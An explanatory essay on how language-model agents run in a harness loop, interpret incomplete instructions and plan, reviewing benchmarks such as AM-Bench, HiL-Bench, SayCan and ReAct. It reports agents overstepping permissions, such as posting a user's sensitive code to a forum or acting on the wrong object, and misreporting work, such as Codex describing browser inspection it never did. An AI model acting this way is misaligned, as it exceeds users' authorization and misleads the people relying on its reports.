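# How language-model agents follow instructions, choose actions and respond to feedback, and why their behaviour carries no formal guarantee

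## The agent loop and the meaning of "reactive"

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to produce sentences. A simple chatbot does only this. A language-model agent is the same kind of model inside software that also sends some of the model's output to a computer as commands, adds the results to the text and runs the model again. Programmers use such agents to write and edit code, and researchers have connected them to websites, text games and robots.

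Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, claims that language models used as agents already behave reactively in a rudimentary way, but lack the formal basis that correctness and long-term reliability would require. Judging either claim requires a clear picture of the agent loop and a decision about what "reactive" means, because computer scientists and roboticists use the word for different things.

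### From text predictor to agent

The software around the model is the harness. The environment is whatever the actions change and the results come from, such as a computer, a website or a simulated house. At step t the harness assembles the context C_t, the text that the model takes as input: instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the record so far. The model turns C_t into a probability distribution over possible outputs, and a draw from that distribution gives the action a_t. The harness carries the action out, the environment returns an observation o_t, and the harness appends both:

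a_t ~ π(· | C_t)

C_{t+1} = (C_t, a_t, o_t)

π is the policy, the rule that selects an action given a context. The notation comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which numbers the steps slightly differently, with the agent receiving o_t first and then acting. The full sequence a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2 and so on is the trajectory.

Next-token prediction defines the policy π implicitly, so nobody has to write it out as a table. If an action consists of the tokens x_1, …, x_n, its probability is p(x_1 | C_t) · p(x_2 | C_t, x_1) · … · p(x_n | C_t, x_1, …, x_{n−1}). A command is therefore a likely action to the extent that each of its tokens is likely given the context and the tokens before it.

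*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a working version, the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The context starts with a system message, the tool definitions, general instructions, a message about permissions that lists the folders Codex may write to, and a message naming the current directory, followed by the user's request. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a file called README.md. The model outputs a call to the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Codex runs the command and appends both the call and the file's text to the context. The loop repeats until the model outputs a message to the user instead of a tool call. Because this rule depends only on the kind of output, a message such as "I added the diagram" ends the turn whether or not there is a diagram on the disk.

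The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout a run, while the context and the environment change. Yao and colleagues worked mainly with a frozen model, Google's PaLM-540B. Codex's requests to the server are stateless, so the harness sends the whole conversation again for every call. Anything that looks like memory within the run is therefore text in C_t. Some actions change only that text. In ReAct, for example, the model can write a "thought", a piece of reasoning that has no effect on the environment and returns no observation, so the next context is (C_t, a_t).

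The append rule has one exception. When the conversation grows past a threshold, Codex compacts it, replacing the record with a shorter one. It does this because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a turn. An early version of Codex had the model write a summary as the replacement. Anything the shorter record omits is lost for the rest of the run unless the agent observes it again.

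The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor. One is π(a_t | C_t), which the weights determine. The other is the probability that the environment returns o_t after a_t, given everything that came before. Nobody has a formula for this second probability when the environment is a real computer or website.

The context never holds the environment's full state. The Wikipedia tool in ReAct returns the first five sentences of a page, or the next sentence containing a given string, and the agent has to answer from these excerpts. Codex starts with the name of the current directory, but the contents of README.md enter the context only after a command prints them. The context can also become outdated, because the environment can change after an observation is recorded.

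### A report and a read-only directory

Suppose a user tells an agent like Codex to write a report and save it in the directory /workspace. At the start of the session, the permissions message lists /workspace as writable. A few minutes later the directory becomes read-only, perhaps because an administrator changed a setting, but the context still lists it as writable. The agent outputs a command to write /workspace/report.md, the operating system returns an error such as "Read-only file system", and the harness appends the error to the context. The context now contains both the old statement that the directory is writable and a conflicting record of the failed write.

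Bolin explains that when someone changes Codex's own sandbox settings (the limits on what its shell tool may touch), the harness appends a new permissions message and leaves the old one in place. A change made outside the harness triggers no such message, so the failed write may be the agent's first sign of it.

Many continuations then have some probability under π. The agent might retry the command, check the directory's permissions, save the report in /tmp, try to make /workspace writable, or ask the user. It might also end the run with a final message saying that the report is in place, when nothing has been saved. The right choice is debatable. A copy in /tmp could suit one user but be useless to another whose script collects files from /workspace, and making the directory writable could undo a restriction that someone set on purpose.

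### Three meanings of "reactive"

The oldest of the three usages grew partly out of work on aircraft. In *Statecharts in the Making*, Harel (2009) recalls consulting on the electronics of the Lavi, an Israeli fighter then under development, and asking the engineers what happened when someone pressed a certain button. Page 389 of the first volume of the specification gave one answer, but page 895 of the second volume gave a different one for when an infrared missile was locked on a ground target. By the eighth or ninth such question, even the customer, the air force, did not know the answer. The engineers could give the exact algorithm for measuring the distance to a target, but could not say how the system would respond to a simple event.

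Harel and Pnueli (1985) coined the term "reactive" for systems like this one in *On the Development of Reactive Systems*. According to Maler's *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification*, they defined a reactive system as one that maintains an ongoing interaction with its environment, whereas a classical program maps a static input to a static output and has no contact with the world while it computes. Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, use the word in the same tradition, for systems that an algorithm is to construct from a logical specification. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* describes a reactive system mathematically as a function that takes the finite sequence of inputs so far and returns the next output. An agent's policy has nearly the same form, but it returns a distribution over actions, and the record it takes as input includes the agent's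 own earlier outputs.

One possible objection to calling an agent reactive is that its task ends. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, describe a reactive system as one whose main role is continuing interaction rather than a final result, and a saved report is a final result. They also show how to analyse a finished run like any other, by extending it with an endless series of dummy events. This seems fair for agents, because what happens during the run matters. If an agent saves the report but deletes the user's other files on the way, checking only the report won't reveal the deletion.

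A reactive system in Harel and Pnueli's sense need not respond to anything that happens. Finkbeiner's example is an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource between two clients. It must eventually answer every request with a grant, and it must never give both clients a grant at once. One correct solution ignores the requests and alternates grants between the clients forever.

Roboticists use "reactive" in a much narrower sense. Until the mid-1980s, the standard robot controller built a model of the world from its sensor readings, used the model to make a plan, and then executed the plan. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a controller built in layers, the lowest of which connects sensors to motors fairly directly. A ring of twelve sonars detects nearby objects. The controller treats each object as the source of a repulsive force, adds up the forces,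 and moves the robot away when the total becomes significant, so two people could steer the robot through a doorway by walking towards it. A separate module halts the robot if something is directly ahead.

Brooks does not use the word "reactive" in that paper, and one of its higher layers contains a path-planning module. The label came from the wider movement against robots that plan before they act. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, says that other researchers' work from those years was called "reactive planning", a term Gat considers self-contradictory. Gat describes the reactive approach as an effort to store as little as possible. A robot with no stored model cannot act on an outdated one, but when a sonar beam glances off a wall and the wall disappears from the readings, the robot may drive into it because it does not remember the wall was there.

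A language-model agent is nearly the opposite of this design. During a run, it relies only on its weights and a stored record, and Codex also includes a tool for updating a written plan. The stale line saying that /workspace is writable is the kind of entry the reactive roboticists wanted to do without.

The remaining usage of "reactive" concerns open-loop and closed-loop action. An open-loop agent fixes the whole sequence a_1, …, a_n from C_1 alone, while a closed-loop agent chooses each a_t from C_t, which contains the results of the earlier actions. Maler remarks that control theorists have little use for the word "reactive" here because all their systems are reactive by definition. Gat names two ways in which open-loop execution failed on robots. The world could change while the planner was computing, or a step could turn out differently than the plan assumed, so that the later steps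 ran in the wrong situation. In the second case, researchers often had to chase the robot to hit its emergency stop. In our report example, an open-loop agent would attempt the write, fail, and continue to the next step of its plan, which might be to email the user a link to a file that does not exist.

A single robot can combine a closed loop with parts that are reactive in the robotics sense. In *Exploring GPT-4 for Robotic Agent Strategy with Real-Time State Feedback*, O'Brien and Sims (2025) prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 every two seconds with updated information about a humanoid robot's situation, and the model chose from seven tasks, such as looking around, walking to a ball and kicking it. When the robot fell, a separate routine took over and stood it back up without waiting for the language model. In ten simulated runs in which the robot was pushed to the ground, it reached the ball every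 time.

A closed loop guarantees only that the observation enters the context, not that the next action depends on it. Yao and colleagues show an agent without written reasoning playing a household text game. It keeps issuing actions as if the pepper shaker were in a certain sink, even though the context makes clear that it isn't. An agent adapts when its policy π(· | C_t) shifts in a suitable direction as the last observation changes. After the read-only error, the agent should become less likely to repeat the same write command and more likely to check the permissions.

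### What Delgrange claims

Delgrange wrote the paper as a research agenda for the "Blue Sky Ideas" track of a conference on autonomous agents, and it reports no experiments. In the first of the claim's two sentences, Delgrange writes that language models show "rudimentary forms of reactive behavior", meaning that they interpret instructions, generate sequences of actions and adapt their decisions to feedback. The only work cited in support is ReAct, whose main experiments used a 2022 model with a handful of worked examples in the prompt. The second sentence, on the missing formal backbone, has no citation.

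Delgrange does not define "reactive", so its meaning has to be inferred. The robotics sense fits badly because Brooks's robot did not interpret instructions. The rest of the paper points to Harel and Pnueli's sense. Delgrange contrasts learned agents with reactive synthesis, citing Pnueli and Rosner, in which an algorithm takes a model of the environment and a logical specification and constructs a controller that is correct by design. But "rudimentary" is an odd word for reactivity in that sense, because any program in continuing interaction with an environment fully qualifies, including the arbiter that ignores its inputs. Only the last part of the sentence, about adapting to feedback, could turn out to be false, and it is a claim about closed-loop behaviour. Delgrange therefore most likely takes the word from formal methods and bases the claim on evidence that the loop is closed.

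The two halves of the claim need different kinds of support. One run in which the agent receives the error, checks the permissions and tells the user that /workspace is read-only would show that the behaviour exists, but even a thousand such runs would not prove that the agent never announces a report it failed to save.

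## How an agent interprets an instruction

Delgrange first credits language-model agents with the ability to interpret instructions. The user's request is only one of the texts in the context. Codex also supplies a system message, tool definitions and permissions, and developers who build an application on a model can add standing instructions, such as a template that every report must follow.

In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) describe an agent as a program spread across prompts, tools, memory and other parts, and warn that parts that look harmless separately can fail together. In one of their examples, the prompt instructs an agent to issue refunds, but none of its tools shows whether the returned item has arrived.

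### Learning to follow instructions

A model that has only learned to predict text has no particular tendency to follow instructions. It might continue "Write a report and save it in /workspace" with the next item on a to-do list. Developers change this through instruction tuning, in which they collect instructions paired with good responses and adjust the model's weights to make those responses more probable. For agents, the examples can be whole trajectories, including the tool calls. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a person or a program scores them, and training raises the probability of the ones that scored well.

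The instruction is part of the context C_t, and training has shaped the policy π so that a request for a report makes commands that write a report more probable. The agent has a goal in this sense, and neither method requires a separate record of it.

### Matching words to actions

The agent also has to match its words to actions the environment allows, which researchers call grounding. Two systems from 2022 show why this was hard for early agents.

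*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on planning tasks for a simulated household that supports 42 basic actions, such as "walk" and "open". GPT-3 was given one example of a task with its steps, then wrote the steps for a new task, such as "make breakfast", from its name. Ten people judged whether the steps would complete each task, and said yes 78% of the time, compared with 70% for plans people had written under the simulator's stricter format. But only 8% of GPT-3's plans could run in the simulator. Some steps used words it did not recognise, such as "microwave the chocolate milk". A plan could also fail by skipping a step that people take for granted, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk.

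To fix this, Huang and colleagues used a second language model to compare each phrase with all 47,522 steps the simulator allowed and replace it with one of similar meaning. They added the replacement to the prompt before GPT-3 wrote the next step, and chose an example task similar to the new one. The share of plans that could run rose to 73%, but the share that people judged correct fell to 66%, partly because a phrase like "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" has no single equivalent among the allowed steps. GPT-3 also planned in an open loop, without observing the house.

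Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, brought the current situation into the choice. Their system, SayCan, controlled a robot in an office kitchen. Instead of writing freely, the language model scored a fixed list of skills, each with a short description ℓ such as "find a sponge". A second function, learned by reinforcement learning, estimated the chance that the robot would complete the skill from its current state s. The robot then chose the skill with the highest product:

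score(ℓ) = p(ℓ | instruction, skills so far) · p(success | s, ℓ)

The rule treats the first factor as the probability that the skill is the right next step, and assumes that a failed skill makes no progress.

Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" while the robot is facing an empty counter. With invented numbers, three of its options might score as follows:

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success | Product |
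|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model alone would have the robot reach for a sponge that isn't there. SayCan chooses "find a sponge", adds this to the text and scores every skill again. With the sponge now in view, picking it up might score 0.60 · 0.85 = 0.51. The process repeats until "done" scores highest.

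In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of 101 instructions, and the robot completed the whole task for 74%. Without the second factor, SayCan chose correctly for only 67%. The difference was largest for instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the kitchen, where SayCan chose correctly 64% of the time with the second factor and 18% without it. Instruction tuning mattered less than one might expect. When FLAN, a smaller model with instruction tuning, replaced PaLM, the larger model that SayCan normally used, SayCan planned correctly 70% of the time.

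SayCan's product has no factor for the user's permission, though. In our report example, a command that makes /workspace writable could score well on both factors, since it would help to save the report and might well succeed, even if the user would not accept it.

### What the instruction leaves open

Even before the directory becomes read-only, the request to write a report and save it in /workspace leaves a good deal undecided:

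- what the report should cover, and in what format
- whether the agent may overwrite an existing report.md
- whether a copy in /tmp would do if /workspace is unavailable
- whether the agent may change the directory's permissions
- which other files it may read or alter on the way
- when it should stop and ask
- what it must check before announcing that the report is saved

Users often leave necessary requirements out of their instructions. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 recorded sessions with coding agents and found that 56% of the first instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Sometimes the user doesn't know about these requirements. In the paper's main example, a checkout page keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone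 through, so an agent that does exactly as asked will charge customers twice.

Liu and colleagues then built TiGanEval, a benchmark of 64 tasks with five requirements each. An agent could discover every requirement by examining the project, but the first instruction covered at most two. The success rates of eight frontier models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with this instruction than with a full specification. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, fell from 64% to 11%. Success meant meeting all five requirements, and the instruction covered none of them in 39% of the tasks, so these figures describe severe omissions rather than typical ones. The models met more of the requirements when prompted to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed than when prompted to follow it literally.

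The effect of an omission depends on what is missing. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks and wrote versions in which the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints were vague or absent. Five models in four harnesses attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs. The evaluators checked whether the agent finished the intended task and whether it kept to the constraints in the full version, even if it had never received them.

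| Missing from the instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the request omitted the goal, most agents left the task unfinished, which a user would notice. When it omitted the constraints, agents finished as often as before, but every finished run broke the rules. The requests did not contain those rules and the benchmark was designed to put restricted tools within reach, so it would be unfair to call this disobedience. Still, the agents' default behaviour almost never matched the unstated limits, and a test that checked only whether the work was finished would have passed these runs.

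Agents can also act on the wrong object when an instruction is vague about its target. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting stale branches, and varied how clearly the prompt identified the action and its object. A prompt might refer to "the old one" when several objects fitted. The paper's abstract reports that the agents acted on the wrong object or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but its introduction gives the same range for only those runs in which the agent acted. Signs that a mistake would affect shared or production systems barely made the agents less likely to act.

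In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 real cases of agents overstepping their permission. They left the forbidden actions technically possible, reasoning that being able to delete a file does not give an agent permission to delete it. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but the agent posts sensitive code there from the user's account. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and increasing their reasoning effort hardly changed the rate.

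What counts as overstepping is less clear in our report example. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) lists gaining privileges beyond what the task needs as a violation. The task needs an extra privilege if it means saving a file in a read-only directory, but might not if it means delivering a report.

### Asking or guessing

An agent given an incomplete instruction can ask the user, state an assumption and carry on, or carry on without noticing the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) uses these three categories for research agents. The same three responses are possible when instructions conflict. Developers commonly train models to rank a developer's instructions above a user's, but that doesn't help when a single request contradicts itself, such as a request for statistics on northern Californian schools that names southern ones.

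That example comes from Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, who tested whether agents know when to ask. They took 300 software and database tasks and put three to five gaps or contradictions into each. The agents could put questions to a simulated person, who answered only if the question addressed one of these gaps. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that did so, and recall is the share of gaps that its questions resolved. The benchmark combines them:

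Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, giving a combined score of 14.5%. Asking about everything is therefore a poor strategy, as it would be with a real colleague.

With all the information supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for what was missing, it solved fewer than 40%, the best result of the four models. On the software tasks, the best model solved only about a tenth. Newer models have since replaced all four. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never solve without asking, so the results measure how well agents ask rather than how often ordinary work requires it.

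Asking all the questions at the start wouldn't solve this, because Claude's questions resolved only 11% of the gaps in the database tasks when it had just the task description, compared with 61% when it could also explore the database. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude submitted its work even though it had written in its reasoning that it was stuck.

Training can improve how agents ask about unclear instructions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with reinforcement learning. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks. An agent in *CLEAT* (2026) that was also trained to ask did so on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it correctly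 judged whether to ask on about 84% of vague and clear instructions combined.

Missing constraints remain difficult because the agent may have no sign that a rule exists. AM-Bench estimates that if every agent that asked for clarification received the full instruction, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% where the constraints were missing. Some evidence links asking with staying within limits. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. This is a correlation, and the agents may have asked more often on tasks where the limits were easier to see.

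### When the details arrive late

Asking helps only if the agent makes good use of the answer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this with chat models by splitting complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. In one school maths problem, the user first asked how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then revealed over several turns how many snowballs Jay makes in an hour, how many Jay wants and how quickly they melt. The study tested 15 models on 600 instructions across six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries, with ten runs per setting.

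Models scored on average 39% lower when they received the instruction in pieces than when they received it all at once. The paper also describes the loss as a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a smaller relative drop. Models that received all the pieces together in one list kept about 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces does not explain the loss.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction repeatedly and compared the 90th and 10th percentile scores. The 90th percentile, which measures what a model can do on a good run, fell by 16%, but the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then rely on those first attempts. This is a plausible risk for agents too, because the append rule keeps an early attempt in C_t, and the agent may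 also have left files behind.

Repeating the earlier pieces at every turn raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 65.3%, still far below the 93.0% it reached with the full instruction. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the diagnosis, attributing the loss to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it rather than to a lack of capability. They also report a method that reduces the loss.

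The models in the 2025 study are now old, and its conversations were simulated. But newer agents still do worse when they receive information late. In TiGanEval, a simulated user described what went wrong after each failed submission, and GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate rose from 11% to 30% over four submissions. With the full specification, its success rate was more than twice as high after just one submission.

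### Which trajectories are correct?

These benchmarks can mark a run right or wrong because their designers fixed the requirements in advance. TiGanEval treats each requirement r_i as a test that returns 1 or 0 for the final state x, so the work succeeds when r_1(x) · r_2(x) · … · r_n(x) = 1. An ordinary instruction does not come with a list of requirements, and the choice of list can change the verdict. Of the AM-Bench runs without stated constraints, 77.5% succeeded when judged only on finishing the task, but none did when also judged on the unstated rules.

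Some trajectories in our report example are wrong on any sensible reading of the instruction, such as one in which the agent finishes by announcing a report it never saved. But suppose the agent makes /workspace writable, saves the report there and tells the user exactly what it did. This is probably correct if the user owns the directory and just wants the file, but it is a serious mistake if an administrator locked the directory to preserve evidence for an audit. The instruction is the same in both cases, so anyone translating it into logic or writing a test for it has to decide first whether changing the permissions is allowed.

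## From model output to a sequence of actions

After interpreting its instruction, an agent still has to produce commands that a computer can run, usually many in a row. This is the second ability that Delgrange attributes to language models.

### One action, from tokens to effect

Suppose the agent in our report example has finished its draft and is about to save it. The model typically writes some reasoning first, such as "The draft is complete, so I'll save it". It then writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments:

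`{"tool": "write_file", "path": "/workspace/report.md", "content": "..."}`

The model's output changes nothing outside the context until the harness acts on it. The harness parses the text, separating the tool's name from its arguments, and may check that the tool exists and that the action is permitted. It then runs the tool, and the operating system either writes the file or returns an error. The result, converted into text, becomes the observation o_t.

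Developers can rule out malformed calls with constrained decoding. They write a grammar, a set of rules defining which strings count as valid calls. Before each token, software works out the set V of tokens that could still lead to a valid string. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

p′(x) = p(x) / Σ_{v ∈ V} p(v) if x is in V, and p′(x) = 0 otherwise

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a token that would break the format, and 0.3 and 0.1 to two allowed tokens, removing the first raises the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. When this is done at every step, the output can be malformed only if a length limit cuts it short.

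This guarantee covers only the form of the call. A grammar that accepts any string as a path will accept a path to the wrong file. A stricter grammar could allow only paths inside /workspace, but it would still accept the write command after the directory became read-only, because its rules don't cover the current state of the disk. A grammar can even make the choice of action worse. If it allows only tool calls, the model has to call a tool even when it should ask the user a question.

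### Failures where model and harness meet

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, studied bugs that appear only when a harness mishandles a particular model output. They read 3,037 bug reports from the coding agents Codex and Gemini-CLI, and from LangChain and CrewAI, which developers use to build their own agents. They found 255 such bugs.

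Some failures began with a valid call. In one, the model wrote a commit message (a note describing a change to code) that contained backticks. Gemini-CLI passed the message through the shell, which treats text between backticks as a command to run, so the shell dropped those words from the message. The argument was a valid string, so no grammar for tool calls would have rejected it.

The harness also affects what happens after a bad output. When a model supplied unexpected arguments, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model so that it could try again, and in 13 of its 29 cases the agent kept repeating much the same action.

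The most common symptom, with 108 cases, was a silent error, in which the agent appeared to work normally but the result was wrong. In one case, Codex gave a user a detailed account of opening a browser's developer tools and inspecting the network traffic, but it had no access to those tools and the harness had recorded no such calls. Bug reports cover only the errors that somebody noticed, so the true share of silent errors is probably higher.

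Constrained decoding could prevent some of these bugs. In 49 cases the output did not match the format the harness required, and in 11 the model used a tool or argument name that did not exist. But in the most frequent type, with 67 cases, the model produced output the harness could accept but did not follow its instructions, and 54 of these cases led to silent errors. Users and developers sometimes disagree about where to fix such bugs. After Codex overwrote a user's changes to a file, the user suggested that the harness check the file's version before each edit. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and that the problem had to be fixed in the model.

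### Four ways to produce a sequence

The simplest way to produce a sequence is to choose one action at a time in a closed loop, so that the agent can respond to each result. This takes at least one model call per action, and each call has to process a longer context than the last. An action that seems sensible can still make a later one impossible.

Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, built a small game with this property. The agent must turn one list into another by removing items, working only from left to right. To turn [a, b, c, d] into [b, d], it has to remove a and then c, which by then has moved from the third position to the second. If it removes c first, it can never remove a. Because mistakes are final, even occasional ones ruin long tasks. To measure how much planning mattered, they gave agents a hint at every step, describing a subtask on an optimal path. The hints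 generally helped Qwen3 models across three games. They did little for Gemma 3 models in the list game, where a reminder of the list's current contents helped much more.

An agent can instead write the full plan first and carry it out in an open loop. This can take a single model call, and a person or a checking program can inspect the whole plan before the agent acts. But the plan cannot include details the agent hasn't observed yet, such as the right edit to a file it hasn't read.

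A third option is for the model to write a program as its action, such as a script that tests whether /workspace is writable, saves the report there if so, and otherwise saves it in /tmp and prints a warning. One model call can then produce many actions, so a loop over 500 files needs no more calls than a loop over two. The script responds to results only in ways the model wrote in advance, and an unforeseen error can stop it partway, with some files changed and others not. Programs are also harder to supervise than single calls, because a list of permitted tools reveals little about what an arbitrary script will do. They can be difficult to stop, too. In a case from Chen and colleagues, Codex stopped a command that had run too long, but a second process started by that command kept running, and Codex went on waiting for its output.

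Finally, an agent can search over alternatives. It generates several candidate actions, estimates how promising each is, explores what might follow, and backs out of dead ends. SayCan's scoring of its skills is a search one step deep. A full search with k options at each of d steps considers k + k² + … + k^d continuations, which is 363 for three options and five steps. Practical systems discard most of these early, so they depend on good estimates of which ones to keep. The agent also needs a way to try an action without lasting consequences. This is possible for a file edit, which it can test on a copy of the folder, but not for sending an email, which it can't undo.

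Explicit search also requires the model to carry out the procedure correctly. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had open models answer planning questions while keeping files of states to explore, states already visited, dead ends and candidate answers. Seven of the eight models that could use this setup were no more accurate overall than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

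### ReAct and its critics

ReAct is the best-known example of acting one step at a time. Yao and colleagues tested it on four tasks: answering questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA), checking claims against Wikipedia (FEVER), completing household tasks that can take more than 50 steps in a text game (ALFWorld), and shopping in a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products (WebShop). The prompt contained a few worked examples with thoughts, actions and observations. For comparison, they also tested an acting-only version without the thoughts and a reasoning-only version without the actions and observations.

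| Success or accuracy (%) | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| Earlier system trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

The ALFWorld scores are the best of several attempts. Yao and colleagues left out a stronger trained system than BUTLER, the one in that column, because it had been trained on all the types of household task together. Across six sets of examples, ReAct averaged 57% and never fell below 48%, so even its worst result beat acting alone. Its advantage was much smaller on the Wikipedia tasks, and on HotpotQA it did slightly worse than reasoning alone. In a sample of HotpotQA failures that Yao and colleagues examined, invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the reasoning-only failures and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's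 failures were reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions.

In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether mixing reasoning with acting explained these gains. PaLM was no longer available, so they used newer models and varied the worked examples. In one variation, they moved all the thoughts to the start of each example. Success on ALFWorld rose for four of the five models (from 27.6% to 46.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, for example) but fell from 56.6% to 50% for Claude Opus. One version of GPT-4 succeeded 70% of the time without any thoughts, compared with 26.7% with them.

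They also replaced the useful thoughts with advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. GPT-3.5-Turbo did about as well as before, but Claude Opus fell to 30%, which suggests the content of the thoughts mattered for that model. The GPT-4 and Claude scores come from only 60 games each, so small differences between them mean little.

Changes to the example tasks had much larger effects. When both examples showed a different kind of household task from the one tested, every model's success rate fell below 7%. Replacing names of objects and places in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate from 27.6% to 1.6%, although other models lost less. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly imitating the examples.

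GPT-3.5-Instruct also failed when the examples included the step it needed. Heating food includes putting it in a microwave, yet when the examples showed heating, the model's success rate on tasks about putting objects somewhere fell from 18% to zero. Failure on a heating task is weaker evidence, since it might only reflect that an example about putting an object somewhere doesn't show how to heat food.

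In all of these variations, the agent still received an observation after each action, so the study does not show that feedback is useless. But it does weaken ReAct as evidence that models adapt by reasoning about feedback, and ReAct is the only source Delgrange cites for that claim.

Training on whole trajectories has since made agents less dependent on examples in the prompt. Yao and colleagues had already tried a simple version, training smaller models to reproduce 3,000 ReAct trajectories that ended in correct answers. This training moved ReAct from the worst of four methods on the smaller models to the best. A model with 8 billion parameters (weights) trained this way beat every prompting method on a model with 62 billion.

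Developers now train models such as Qwen3 partly through reinforcement learning on multi-turn interactions. An agent like Codex starts with instructions and tool definitions but no example trajectories, because its model learned during training to call tools and read their results.

The bug reports that Chen and colleagues studied show a likely benefit of this training. In one LangChain case, the program crashed because the user's chosen model replied conversationally instead of with the "Thought" and "Action" labels that ReAct had made standard. Of the 49 bugs caused by such mismatches, 39 came from LangChain and CrewAI, where users combine a harness with a model of their choice. Chen and colleagues suggest that Codex and Gemini-CLI had fewer because their developers designed harness and model around similar formats. The question that Bhambri and colleagues raised still applies after training,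 but it becomes how closely a task resembles the examples in the training data rather than those in the prompt.

### Do language models plan?

The critique of ReAct is part of a longer dispute over whether language models plan or only continue familiar patterns. In this research, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal, given a complete description of what each action requires and changes. For example, driving a truck to a city requires a road from the truck's current location and changes where the truck is. Because the description is complete, a program can check exactly whether a given plan works.

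Kambhampati argued in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that models perform "universal approximate retrieval", recalling text that resembles plans without working out whether the steps fit together. Kambhampati suggested that apparent successes came from tasks whose subgoals do not interfere with each other, or from people correcting the model through repeated prompts. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) gives models the more limited role of proposing plans, which reliable external programs then check.

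The main evidence came from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and Marquez, 2022), a benchmark designed because common-sense tasks make it hard to tell planning from recall. In its Blocksworld problems, the model must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same problems but changes the names used in them, so a model that works from the rules should do equally well on both.

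Two years later, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the plain versions, but none solved even 5% of the Mystery versions. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the strange names back, GPT-4 solved only 10%.

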